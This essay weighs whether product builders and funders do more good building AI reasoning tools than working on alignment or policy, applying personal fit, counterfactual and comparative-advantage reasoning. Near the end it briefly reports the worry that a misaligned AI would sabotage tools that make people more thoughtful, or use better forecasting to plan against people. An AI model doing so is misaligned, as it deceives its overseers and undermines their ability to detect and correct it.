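# Product builders and funders: the case for AI reasoning tools over alignment and policy work

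## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Advanced AI could do very large harm, because systems pursue goals nobody intended or because people misuse them. Two established fields try to reduce that risk. Alignment work is technical research and engineering meant to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It includes testing for dangerous behaviour ("evaluations") and studying what goes on inside a model ("interpretability"). Policy work is research, advocacy and government service concerned with how societies govern AI. A newer and smaller field builds reasoning tools, which are AI products meant to help people find out what is true, forecast, deliberate or decide. People in the field often call it "AI for epistemics", after the philosophers' word for matters of knowledge and belief.

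Some people who worry about AI risk argue that software engineers, designers, product managers and certain funders do more good building or funding AI reasoning tools than working on alignment or policy, because the tools suit their skills. For example, an engineer who has spent ten years building consumer apps and now wants a job that bears on AI risk could join a startup that makes an AI research assistant, apply to a team that tests new models for dangerous abilities, or take a fellowship in a congressional office. Whether the startup is the right choice depends partly on the engineer and partly on what each field lacks.

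### What the work consists of

Reasoning tools come in several types. Forecasting systems estimate how likely future events are, fact-checkers assess whether claims are accurate, and research assistants find and summarise evidence. Deliberation and negotiation aids help groups reach agreement. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) imagines a tool that simulates thousands of hours of bargaining before it proposes a deal.

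Elicit's *Machine Learning Engineer*, a job advert live in 2026, gives a fair picture of the daily work. Elicit makes a research assistant that searches 125 million papers. An engineer there might build a workflow that combines genetics, chemistry, clinical and regulatory data to help a drug company decide which biological target to pursue, or an interface that lets users inspect and correct the model's output. The company wants strong software engineering and "strong product sense", and it discourages applicants who mainly want to run research experiments. There is also work for designers and product managers. *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022), a recruiting post from Ought, the organisation that first developed Elicit, gives as one everyday problem whether to show users a short answer that feels magical or the workings behind it, which slow them down but give them grounds for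 trust.

Alignment work ranges from mathematics to something close to ordinary software engineering. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, theoretical researchers spend much of their time proving theorems or developing formal frameworks, while empirical researchers write a lot of code. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, advertised a job near the empirical end in 2026, titled *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The person hired connects a new model to the software that lets it act on a computer, runs it on a set of tasks, reads the transcripts for bugs, and writes up the results for regulators and the public. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes a more scientific job, in which the person hired builds and runs machine learning experiments to understand and steer how powerful systems behave.

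Policy work is harder to define. Joel Burke, a fellow with TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, describes spending one day meeting constituents and another preparing a memo, background on the witnesses and questions for the member to ask at a hearing. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Nickelson recounts a year on a senator's commerce team and answers most questions about the job with "it depends". The Horizon Fellowship, which places technical people in US government offices and think tanks, doesn't require previous policy experience. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that even fairly junior people can make a big difference, because decision makers often defer to staff.

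Pay is not a reason for the engineer to choose the startup. METR pays $286,000 to $503,000, Elicit pays $185,000 to $320,000 plus equity, and Horizon pays its fellows $78,000 to a little over $190,000.

Reasoning tools and alignment work overlap. In 2022, Ought presented its tools as alignment work because they broke hard questions into small steps that a person could check, and because records of those steps could later be used to train safer models. The idea that people should work on tools as a separate field came afterwards. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for this most forcefully, but for a wider class of software that also includes automated alignment research, information security and screening for dangerous pathogens. Its argument for the whole class does not necessarily apply to fact-checkers.

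### Fit, margins and counterfactuals

"Product builder" is Ought's term for web developers, designers, product managers, founders and generalist software engineers, whose main skill is making software that other people use. Ought left out operations, finance and human resources.

Personal fit is how productive someone would be in a role compared with others likely to take it. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* makes it a ratio, the person's long-run productivity in the job divided by the average productivity of the other likely takers, and then multiplies:

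total impact = (average impact of the option) × (personal fit)

Someone who would be twice as productive in a job as the usual recruit has a fit of 2 for it. They should prefer it to a job where they would be average, unless the other job does more than twice as much good per person.

To guide a newcomer, the formula must use a field's marginal value, which is the good done by one more average person as the field now stands. This can differ a lot from the average value. *EA Concept*, an introductory page from the effective altruism movement, illustrates the difference with water and diamonds. Water matters far more in total, but a person with a running tap gains almost nothing from another gallon. Similarly, alignment could matter more than reasoning tools overall while an extra engineer does more good working on the tools, or the reverse.

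The choice then depends heavily on fit, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one more average person adds 100 units of good in alignment and 60 in reasoning tools. An engineer with a fit of 1 in alignment and 2 in tools would add 100 units in alignment and 120 in tools, and so should build tools. If the engineer's fit in alignment were 1.3, alignment would be the better choice, at 130 units against 120. Tools are the better choice only when the engineer's fit there is more than about 1.7 times their fit in alignment, which is the ratio of the two marginal values (100 to 60).

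Few people know their own fit to that precision. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* reports a meta-analysis of hiring methods in which structured interviews predicted later performance best, with a correlation of 0.42. Years of relevant experience correlated only 0.07. These figures compare candidates for the same job, so they do not imply that a designer would do as well at proving theorems as at design. But they are a reason to distrust a builder's confident guess about how much better they would do at one kind of work than another, and to prefer a short trial of the work, which correlated 0.33 with performance.

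Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if someone takes a role and what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives the patient but damages the patient's spine, a worse result than if the paramedics had done it. Job applicants seldom make things worse, but they do displace one another. If the startup's second-choice candidate would have added 90 units, hiring our engineer, who adds 120, raises the startup's output by only 30. The engineer's counterfactual impact also includes whatever the second-choice candidate does instead. The best role for one person can therefore depend on other people's options, which is why comparative advantage matters.

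### The argument in four premises

Pieced together from its advocates, the case for sending builders to reasoning tools has four premises:

1. Reasoning tools would do a good deal to reduce the risks from AI.
2. Product builders are much better at making these tools than at alignment or policy work.
3. Without these builders, the tools would not arrive soon enough.
4. Alignment and policy do not badly need most of these builders.

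The claim about risk assumes that disasters can result from misjudgment. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors", because almost no powerful people want a takeover but many underestimate its likelihood. The essay's author would more than halve their estimate of that likelihood if people's beliefs about it became well calibrated. Todd, in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (2024), adds that leaders may have to judge quickly how likely a given system is to be misaligned, or how its release would affect the economy, and that even slightly better answers could be very valuable.

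That halving, though, assumes that beliefs have already improved. To have that effect, a tool must improve beliefs itself, and decision-makers must use it, believe it when the answer is unwelcome, and be free to act on what they learn. The head of an AI company who accepts a frightening forecast may still press on because a rival will. Experiments can test whether a tool improves beliefs by comparing the judgements of people with and without it. For the other steps, the best evidence would be a record of tools changing real decisions. Tools could also do harm. In a 2026 article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought worries most about tools that mislead people on questions where nobody can check the answer, and about mediocre tools that win trust early and then keep it.

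The premise about fit is plausible, but its advocates offer little data for it. Ought told engineers that parts of its work needed no machine learning experience, and told product managers that its trade-offs would look familiar, but it was recruiting for its own product at the time. The premise also depends on how hard alignment jobs are to enter, and they are more accessible than they sound. METR requires strong software engineering but lists research taste among its "nice to haves". 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for some empirical research roles right away, even without a machine learning background. So the premise looks weak for an engineer who is happy reading logs and fixing infrastructure, and much stronger for a designer or product manager. Todd's list of what a founding team needs gives the premise mixed support. It includes product skill, alongside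 forecasting, AI expertise and knowledge of a particular kind of user, but Todd thinks a founder could probably fill a gap in any of these within a year. If so, the same founder might also be able to learn to run evaluations in a year. Evidence on this premise can come from hiring requirements, studies of people who change fields, and experiments on how much good design improves a tool.

A builder's counterfactual impact is the value of having a tool earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. Qureshi concedes that companies have strong reasons to build good forecasting systems for financial traders, but they have far less reason to build tools for reasoning about ethics. Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. It expects gains of a few weeks or months for the most commercially attractive applications, and of many months or even years for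 neglected ones. That extra time could be very valuable just before a dangerous capability arrives, but worth almost nothing after the important decisions have been made.

By 2026 Forethought thought that a shortage of development effort had become a bigger obstacle than it was two years earlier, because developers could already make several useful tools with existing models but had not. It also expected that as AI takes over more of the engineering, progress will depend less on builders who mainly write code and more on computing power, adoption, trust and ways of checking quality. The best evidence here would be what builder programmes have shipped, who uses it, and how long commercial products took to catch up.

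The remaining premise, that alignment and policy can spare these people, is the easiest to get wrong, because a field can badly need people and still be unable to absorb them. 80,000 Hours calls alignment roles "very hard to get" and blames a shortage of managers. An engineer who is rejected several times might conclude that the field doesn't need engineers, even though the same page reports a strong need for skilled ones and METR says that many of its more ambitious plans depend on running far more evaluations than it has so far. Vacancies, admission rates and employers' accounts of which posts stay empty can help distinguish a lack of need from a lack of places.

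The claim about fit makes this an argument specifically about builders. Without it, someone could accept that the tools matter and that the market will deliver them late, and conclude only that somebody should make them.

### Money instead of skill

The parallel argument for funders is that the tools matter, other money will not arrive in time, and alignment and policy work can do without these particular grants. But money is easier to redirect than skill. An engineer cannot turn ten years of product experience into legislative experience, whereas money for a forecasting tool could instead pay for an evaluation or a policy fellowship. The exceptions are when law, a mandate, reputation or the funder's own expertise restricts how the money can be used. A foundation whose charter limits it to scientific software has a narrower choice. So, to a lesser degree, does a donor who made a fortune in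 software and can judge a product team but not an interpretability proposal. A funder with no such limits has to defend the grant on marginal value alone.

Donations can be replaceable in much the same way as jobs. The EA Forum's entry on replaceability considers whether somebody else would have filled the gap if a donation had not been made. Within a single field, the answer for money can differ from the answer for people because extra labour and extra capital may bring different returns, as the EA Forum's *Diminishing returns* points out. Reasoning tools could be short of founders but have plenty of money, or the reverse. If Forethought is right that computing power will become a main constraint, the case for funders could grow stronger and the case for builders weaker.

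### What each person gives up

The argument also depends on who hears it. Ought addressed people in ordinary software jobs. If an engineer who would otherwise have stayed at a payments company leaves to build a fact-checker, AI safety loses little beyond any donations the engineer might have made from the old salary. The tool then only has to be worth more than that loss, and the engineer's fit for alignment work hardly matters.

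Forethought's 2025 article addresses people who already work on existential risk, meaning threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. When someone leaves an evaluation team to build a fact-checker, the team loses the evaluations that person would have run and knowledge of AI risk that a replacement may take years to acquire. Forethought's case for moving such people is that the tools can direct large amounts of AI labour, that too few people have explored them, and that builders can work in parallel while policy people compete for a few ways to exert influence. Those claims may be right, but they concern the value of the field rather than product talent, and would apply to someone who had never shipped a product.

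The engineer choosing between Elicit, METR and Congress has an outsider's CV but gives up something closer to what an insider would. This engineer has already decided to leave consumer apps, so choosing the startup means giving up the evaluation job or the fellowship, provided METR or a congressional office would really have made an offer. Real careers are often messier still. *Expanding EA's AI builder community* (2025) is by a recruiter who works full time on drawing people concerned with existential risk into building AI applications, but who admits to seeing few, "if any", that seem worth supporting wholeheartedly. The recruiter once worked in AI governance, but left because of unease about helping to impose permanent restrictions on a technology that people barely understood. The recruiter gave up a handful of contract projects to start recruiting.

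## What comparative advantage tells a person choosing a career

When an engineer takes a job, other people's careers change too, because the candidates who lose out go somewhere else. The engineer can treat everyone else's plans as fixed and pick the role in which they would do the most good, which is their single-player advantage. Or they can allow for how others will adjust and pick the role in which they add most to the group's total, which is their comparative advantage. The two are often the same job. Benjamin Todd tried to work out when they differ in his 2018 research notes for 80,000 Hours, *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, which he described as pretty uncertain.

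### Carlie and Dave

Todd imagines two people who can each work in research or in outreach. The numbers are units of good done.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If both fields can use any number of people, Carlie and Dave can each choose without considering the other, and both should do outreach, for a total of 11.

Now suppose that each field has only one useful place, so a second person there adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, their total output is 8. If they swap, it is 6. So Dave should do research, even though he is worse at it than at outreach, and worse at it than Carlie. His personal fit also favors outreach, where he is 57% as productive as Carlie, compared with 50% in research. The best assignment depends on how much each of them would give up by leaving outreach, which is 5 units for Carlie and only 3 for Dave.

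Economics textbooks usually define comparative advantage by ratios, which here give the opposite answer to Todd's. Dave gives up 4 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Carlie gives up only 3.5, so a textbook would send Carlie to research. Todd's method is right if the good done in one field adds to the good done in the other, and the textbook method is right if each field multiplies the value of the other. Todd's appendix includes a case with multiplication, but there he lowers Dave's outreach score from 4 to 3. With that change, Dave should still do research (7 × 1 = 7, against 2 × 3 = 6). With the original 4, he should do outreach (7 × 1 = 7, against 2 × 4 = 8).

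When the choice is close, it depends on how the results of the two jobs combine as well as on how good each person is at each job. Some reasoning tools would probably multiply the output of alignment work, such as an AI research assistant that alignment researchers use every day. Others, such as a fact-checker for newspaper readers, would mostly add a separate benefit.

### When other people's options matter

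Todd thinks the two kinds of advantage are most likely to come apart under three conditions:

1. Extra people in a role add less and less (diminishing returns), or different roles make each other more valuable (complementarity).
2. People respond to each other's choices.
3. The skills people have are a poor match for the skills the group needs.

Diminishing returns are common because groups usually fill their most valuable posts first. A research group that needs an economist, a biologist and a psychologist gains much less from a second economist. Similarly, a third good applicant adds little to an evaluation team with two vacancies. It's less clear whether returns diminish in the same way for people who found companies to make reasoning tools, because they don't take posts that others wanted, though they do compete for money and users. Todd advises people who aren't filling a limited number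 of positions to do whatever does most good at the margin and not worry about comparative advantage. He also suspects that comparative advantage matters less in large groups, where one more person hardly changes the value of the next.

Returns can also increase, at least for a while. In one of Todd's variations, the value of a field grows with the square of the talent in it, so Carlie and Dave should both do outreach because they achieve more together. A young field could work like this if its builders share test data, users and lessons about what failed. That would be a reason to send more people into reasoning tools than the simple model suggests, but nobody has shown that the field works this way.

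Complementarity matters within a company as well as between fields. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* describes a startup whose founders are all great engineers and average at everything else. Someone still has to sell and someone has to manage, so the founders who lose least by giving up engineering should take those jobs. An engineer who joins a tools company because engineering is their best skill may find that it already has enough engineers and needs someone to persuade government departments to use the product.

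Complementarity can also determine who should earn the money and who should do the work. Todd imagines 30 people like Carlie, who can each produce 3 units of good directly or earn and donate $4, and 30 like Dave, who can each produce 1 unit or donate $2. Each person who works directly costs $2. If all the Daves donate, their $60 supports all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 of the Carlies donate instead, their $80 supports the other 40 people, who produce only 60. The Daves should therefore be the ones to donate, even though each Carlie could donate more. Similarly, a high salary in ordinary software doesn't by itself show that a builder should keep that job and donate.

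Comparative advantage should guide career choices only if people respond to each other's choices. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, then in Todd's model Carlie adds nothing by joining him, so she should do research and produce 2. According to Todd, people respond more when news about what is needed spreads well, when they are willing to act on it, and when they agree about what is best. People in the debate over reasoning tools often disagree about what is best, and someone who thinks the tools matter more than alignment will not change jobs to make up for a colleague who thinks the reverse. In an ordinary labour market, wages rise where people are scarce and draw others in, but no employer's wages track how much a job reduces the risk from AI.

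Todd gives the example of a group that needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff, but in which 70% of members are best suited to research. Some of those members should probably do operations instead. Software engineers might be in surplus too. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) discussed engineers in the effective altruism movement who kept their jobs in order to donate. It argued that the movement could have so many good engineers that some of them had a comparative advantage in working directly on the world's problems, even if they were better at software compared with people in general.

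That is weak evidence about today's product builders. In 2018 Todd still had no survey of members' skills, only an impression that software engineering was relatively common among them. Even if he was right about engineers, the same group could have few designers and product managers.

### The sums for one builder

The simple rule for a builder leaves all of this out. The builder multiplies fit by marginal value for each field, as before, and chooses the field with the larger product.

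Suppose that one more average person adds 10 units of good in alignment and 4 in tools. A builder with a fit of 0.3 for alignment and 2 for tools would add 3 units in alignment and 8 in tools. They should build tools, even though the average person would do two and a half times as much good in alignment.

If the builder's fit for alignment rises to 0.9, they would add 9 units there against 8 in tools. They should then choose alignment, even though they are still slightly below average at it and twice as good as the usual recruit at making tools. Alignment becomes the better choice once their fit for it passes 0.8.

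The same product engineer might score 0.3 at interpretability research and 0.9 at running evaluations. The right comparison is with the best alignment job they could actually get. A builder who considers only the mathematical jobs will underestimate their score.

These sums leave out the person who would otherwise have taken the job. To include that person, *Doing good together* starts with the value of the builder's work, subtracts what would have been done in the post anyway, and adds what the displaced candidate does instead. Suppose the next candidate for the alignment post would produce 8 units there, or 3 elsewhere if the builder takes it. The builder then adds 9 − 8 + 3 = 4 units by taking the post. If nobody else would take the tools job, the builder adds the full 8 there, so tools are now the better choice by 4 units. The combined output of both people differs by the same amount,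 at 12 units if the builder takes the alignment post and 16 if the builder makes tools.

80,000 Hours finds that people often subtract what their replacement would have produced in the job but forget to add what that person produces elsewhere. A builder who made this mistake would think they added only 1 unit in alignment, and the case for tools would look stronger than it is. The case would also look too strong if the builder accounted for replacement in alignment but not in tools. If the startup had another candidate, who would produce 5 units there or 1 elsewhere, the builder would add 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 units in tools, the same as in alignment.

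The answer also depends on guesses about strangers. In the case where nobody else wants the tools job, the builder's two options tie at 8 if the next alignment candidate would produce only 4 units in the post, or would produce 8 there but could do 7 units of good elsewhere. The post might also stay empty if the builder turns it down. If *p* is the probability that the next candidate would fill it, the builder adds 9 − 5*p* by taking it. That is less than the 8 from tools when *p* is above 0.2, so with these numbers a modest chance that a good candidate would take the post is enough to make tools the better choice.

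### How much replacement matters

80,000 Hours used to put more weight on replaceability than it does now. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), Todd admitted that the organisation had sometimes implied that a person's direct impact in a job was close to zero because someone else would have done it. He apologised because he feared this had put people off valuable jobs. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or the best candidate may be far better than the next. And a well-matched rival who is turned down can still do good somewhere else.

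In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd thought the top candidate might well have twice the impact of the marginal one, in which case replacement would at worst halve the value of taking the job. He pointed to a hiring round at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, which had more than a hundred applicants with very strong CVs. It gave about 12 people a trial lasting months and hired five, though it had money for more. A long queue of applicants therefore doesn't prove that the next one is nearly as good. The factor of two was only an illustration, but the gap between candidates matters for our builder. If the next alignment candidate would produce 4.5 units instead of 8, the builder adds 7.5 by taking the post, only slightly less than by working on tools.

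Whoever fills a vacancy leaves another one behind, which Todd's thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) calls the "Iteration Effect". 80,000 Hours saw this happen when it hired a researcher in 2015. Several candidates said they were worried about being replaceable and didn't join. Rob Wiblin took the job, and Todd thought he was probably better at it than they would have been. But Wiblin had been running the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. A colleague moved half his time into that role, and the colleague's own project then had to look for a new director. 80,000 Hours points out that hiring one of the other candidates would have avoided two disruptive changes of leadership. A candidate who compared themselves only with Wiblin would have missed that disruption.

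For our builder, the 3 units that the rejected alignment candidate produces elsewhere stand for a whole chain like this. If that candidate takes a job at another safety organisation and displaces someone there, the true figure depends on where that person goes. The builder can't trace the chain very far, but they can at least improve their guess about the first link by asking the employer what it would do if they turned the job down.

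### Two builders and two places

The replacement calculations made tools look better, but the same reasoning can favor alignment even for a gifted product builder. Suppose there are two builders, B and C, and one useful job in each field.

| | Tools | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 1 |

B and C produce a total of 13 if B takes the alignment post and C builds the tools, but only 9 if they swap. This is because B is 5 units better than C at alignment and only 1 unit better at tools. On a single-player view B would build tools, because B is better at tools than at alignment. Unlike the choice between Carlie and Dave, this one doesn't depend on whether the fields' outputs add or multiply, because B's advantage over C is also larger in alignment when measured as a ratio.

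Moving a builder who could do either job into tools therefore gives up the most alignment work. Yet a tools company would prefer B, who makes better products and, being capable of alignment work, may also understand the risks that the tools are meant to reduce. The company would get 8 units from B and 7 from C, and it doesn't bear the loss of 5 units in the alignment post.

The case against moving B depends on a second tool builder adding very little. If tools had two equally useful places, B and C should both take them, for a total of 15. If C arrives second and is less useful for that reason, both should build tools only if C's work keeps more than about 71% of its value (5 of its 7 units). How many people should move therefore depends on how quickly returns fall in each field.

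C also has to be willing to take the tools job. If C will stay at a payments company whatever B does, nobody else takes that job, and B should build tools because B can produce 8 units there and 6 in alignment. This gives people who want more reasoning tools a good reason to recruit from ordinary software companies first. Persuading C to leave the payments company frees B to take the alignment job, while persuading B to leave an evaluation team may produce only 1 more unit of tools than C could have made.

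### Mistakes in using the idea

People often say "comparative advantage" when they mean whatever they are best at. In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* (2022), Ben West describes a kind of reasoning he met among people considering jobs at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Someone who is the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database concludes that they should stay at the company, because charities don't need anyone to optimise it. West objects that this considers only what a person can supply and ignores what the world needs. Sometimes the world needs a slightly below-average graphic designer more than it needs the best database optimiser.

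A comment on West's post illustrates this with an example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, but he could earn $30,000 in that time by filming a commercial. His neighbour would need four hours but would give up only $50 in earnings, so she should mow the lawn. In the comment's variation on the example, James is the best in the world at mowing lawns and is paid no more for commercials than other celebrities. He should still film the commercial, because it is worth so much more than a mown lawn.

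Product builders can make the same mistake. An excellent designer who learns that alignment teams hire few designers may conclude that reasoning tools are their comparative advantage, when they have only established that they are good at design. They also need some reason to think that people need better-designed reasoning tools, and that meeting this need would do a lot of good compared with what they could do, perhaps less well, in alignment or policy. The case for tools offers such reasons, which the database optimiser lacked, but they need evidence beyond the designer's skill.

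West thinks the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. He advises people to apply for the job and let the employer decide, because usually only the hiring manager knows who else is available. One software engineer replied that they had little luck with engineering jobs in the effective altruism movement but had won small prizes in its writing contests, and wondered whether their comparative advantage was in writing. It is sensible to learn from rejections in this way, though a few rejections could also reflect bad luck or unusually strong rivals.

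A hiring manager at METR can judge whether our builder would run evaluations better than the next candidate, but can't easily judge what the builder would add at a startup and has no special knowledge of how valuable reasoning tools are. 80,000 Hours suggests asking managers how much the applicant would contribute, how much the other candidates would, and what those candidates would do if turned down. The answers would replace some of the invented numbers above, but only those for the manager's own post.

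Comparative advantage is much easier to apply when two people know each other and are considering the same two jobs. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and someone called Matt were both deciding whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, even though earning might have been his single-player advantage. Builders can sometimes make the same comparison with a friend who is considering the same startup and safety team. West accepts the theory for cases like this, but thinks they are rare.

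It also helps to compare oneself with the people who might realistically take the jobs in question, rather than with friends, who tend to be good at the same things. An engineer whose friends all have doctorates in machine learning may think they have nothing to offer alignment, even though they would be better at running evaluations than most people who apply to do it. A product manager whose colleagues are all excellent product managers may underrate a skill that hardly anyone else in AI safety has.

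That group will change over time. Todd expects a community to look more like the general population as it grows, so he suggests leaning towards skills that are rare in that population. This advice fits product builders poorly, because designers and product managers may be scarce among people who worry about AI risk but are common in the wider economy. If the field grows, or if tools companies hire people with no particular interest in AI risk, the shortage could end fairly quickly. Knowledge of how AI systems fail would probably stay scarce for longer.

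Few people can learn much about everyone else's options, so Todd recommends starting with single-player advantage and adjusting it only as far as the evidence about other people allows. The adjustment should be larger in groups that coordinate better. For most builders outside the AI safety community, using single-player advantage alone will be close to the best they can do. Someone like B, who already knows the safety teams and their applicants, has more reason to consider other people's options.

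### The number that fit leaves out

80,000 Hours advises people to pick some high-impact paths first and then choose among them by personal fit, because fit doesn't measure how much good a job does.

Todd's own career shows how the order can matter. Around 2015 or 2016, 80,000 Hours told its readers that it was a good time to start working on AI. Todd kept building the effective altruism movement instead, partly because it suited his skills better, and partly because he was still very unsure about AI and a movement can change its priorities later. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that he "almost" wished he had taken the advice. He has since moved to working on AI, because he came to expect advanced systems sooner and so valued direct work on them more.

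The more lopsided a builder's abilities are, the less precisely they need to compare the value of the two fields. Leaving replacement aside, the builder whose fit was 0.3 for alignment and 2 for tools should choose tools as long as an average recruit to tools does more than 15% as much good as an average recruit to alignment. People who disagree sharply about the two fields could still give this builder the same advice. For the builder whose fit for alignment was 0.9, the threshold is 45%. Two advisers who agree about that builder's talents could still recommend different jobs if one puts the figure at 40% and the other at 50%.

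## How many people advocates and sceptics would move, and why

People who have published views on AI tools differ widely about how many others should work on them, and none of them worked the answer out from data. Todd's startup proposal of May 2024 doesn't give a number. He had heard the idea from the researcher Carl Shulman and offered it as something to explore.

Todd argues that if AI may soon advance very fast, it makes sense to build something that improves as AI does, so that its makers can help more just as the problem grows. A forecasting company that relies on the leading models would qualify, provided each new model improves its product and doesn't make it obsolete. He suggests the company start with ordinary paying customers, perhaps in finance, to gain money and credibility. It could also give political leaders a free version, so that they are already using it for other questions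 when a huge decision about AI regulation comes up.

Todd cited a recent paper as evidence that such a product was possible. In it, GPT-4, then a leading model, forecast fairly well after extra training. He also listed five existing projects. He offered no evidence that political leaders would use the product.

His advice also depends on whether someone already has an approach in mind. Those who do should try it on a small scale, and others should join a forecasting organisation or an AI applications company and watch for a concrete problem to solve. He wanted founding teams to have a mix of skills, so if many startups followed his plan, they would need forecasters and AI experts as much as product builders.

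### Percentages and headcounts

Ten months later, in a March 2025 article for Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be making AI tools a focus. They thought the share could easily pass half once the tools become a big deal. OscarD, a reader commenting on the article, put the actual share at the time closer to 5%. In September 2025, Qureshi, writing for 80,000 Hours, asked for a few hundred people.

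These figures are easier to compare as headcounts. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, an April 2026 post by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, cites a count of about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical work. Thirty percent of the 1,100 is 330 people, half is 550, and 5% is 55. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because existential risk also includes pandemics and nuclear war. Forethought's 30% and Qureshi's few hundred are still about the same size, although Qureshi describes Forethought as the more optimistic of the two.

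The two figures differ partly because Forethought's covers its wider class of tools, including automated alignment research, while Qureshi's covers only tools that help people understand the world or coordinate. Qureshi may therefore want more people on reasoning tools than Forethought does. But Qureshi's recruits can come from anywhere, including ordinary software companies, while Forethought wants a share of the people who already work on these risks.

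Forethought is also loose about what counts as focusing on tools. It first suggests that people automate the work they already do, for instance by redesigning their processes and saving examples of good work that could train later systems. An alignment researcher who did this would count towards the 30% without changing jobs. Other people would join startups or help existing institutions automate. Forethought doesn't say how many people should do each, so we can't infer from the 30% how many should leave alignment, let alone how many should build fact-checkers.

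Not all of the new work would suit product builders either. Of the four ways Forethought suggests to speed up a tool, only removing barriers to adoption, such as a poor interface, is mainly product work. The others are collecting data and designing benchmarks, improving models after their main training, and persuading whoever controls computing power to devote it to the tool.

### The reasons for moving people

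One of Forethought's reasons is that a single team can build a useful tool without first getting others to agree. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) contrasts this with slowing down a dangerous technology, where another developer may step in if campaigners discourage the first. Slowing a technology also turns people who wanted it into opponents, while nearly everyone welcomes a beneficial application.

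Building tools doesn't require a consensus, which is a good reason to prefer it to campaigning for a pause in AI development. This isn't a reason to prefer it to alignment work, because interpretability researchers don't need a consensus either. The argument is also weaker for some tools. A system that checks whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty is useless until rival governments accept it, and a fact-checker that contradicts politicians will displease some people.

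If anyone can build a tool, companies can too. Forethought acknowledges in the appendices that commercial developers may take the best opportunities first, and that extra effort may only displace work the market would have done. Automation may also make today's work trivially easy to repeat. Forethought recommends being selective in response, for instance by choosing work that will be slow to automate. That seems sensible, but it rules out many projects, and a larger workforce would have to share the rest.

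Forethought's point about builders working in parallel holds for some tools. For example, 30 teams can build research assistants for 30 kinds of scientist. But the tools in Todd's proposal are meant for the few people who will make the big decisions about AI. Thirty teams that all want the same official to use their product are competing for influence, much as policy advisers do. According to a footnote in the article, tools may be more promising than policy if AI advances faster than governments can respond, but governments that slow might also be late to adopt the tools.

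Forethought's claim that the area is under-explored is better supported, since Qureshi also found only a handful of projects. This is a strong reason for the first few dozen people to move, because they can try the obvious ideas, but a weaker reason for the three-hundredth person.

An area can also be empty because good projects are hard to find. Alejandro Acelas, the recruiter who wrote *Expanding EA's AI builder community*, set out to get 30% of people in existential risk working on AI tools, or at least to find out why that wasn't worth doing. Two months in, Acelas was still trying to work out which kinds of talent were missing. People who did exciting work seldom had a concrete answer when asked how to find more people like them. For a while, the best advice Acelas had for people who wanted to use AI better was to become addicted to AI Twitter. Two months is a short search, but few people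 have described any attempt to act on Forethought's figure.

The claim that the market will be slow has better support. In 80,000 Hours' *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*, an October 2025 interview published the following February, Ajeya Cotra says she thinks that by default AI may not be very good at improving people's reasoning, at moral philosophy or at negotiation. She expects AI to improve fastest where developers can quickly see whether it succeeded, as they can when they run code. Cotra, who had spent nine years at Open Philanthropy and has since joined METR, says her friends in machine learning already got far more help from AI than she did with grant decisions.

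But Cotra also gives a reason not to take people from alignment to fill the gap. A misaligned AI would have an incentive to sabotage tools that make people more thoughtful, because those people might realise it was misaligned. A reasoning tool is therefore worth much more if alignment researchers have made its underlying model trustworthy. In the formal model's terms, the outputs of the two fields partly multiply, so moving too many people into tools could make the tools less valuable.

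Cotra sees the effective altruism movement as an incubator for causes that are still too speculative for most people, such as the possible suffering of AI systems. The movement develops these causes until they no longer need its support. Tools for moral reasoning fit this description well, but a forecasting product for hedge funds doesn't, because investors would pay for it without any altruistic motive. Cotra also wonders whether the movement's comparative advantage is in research, and whether some members who went into operations or policy should return to it. She was thinking of people who would secretly rather be researchers, so her point has little bearing on designers who don't want to do research. It does suggest that the movement should recruit many of its product builders from outside.

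### Why 80,000 Hours is more cautious

80,000 Hours rates work on these tools "sometimes recommended" and lists it among emerging priorities, below core problems such as power-seeking AI. Qureshi gives several reasons for this. It's unclear which projects will be useful, and some will achieve very little because companies would have built the same thing anyway. Others could do harm. Better forecasting might make AI systems better at planning, including planning against people, and a group with superior negotiation tools might use them to seize power. There are also few jobs, so many newcomers would have to start something themselves.

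The profile's ideal recruit is comfortable with ambiguity, entrepreneurial, and a good judge of which projects matter. A superb product engineer could lack all of these traits. Qureshi advises people to build a network in AI safety first, and to find others who can help them think through specific ideas.

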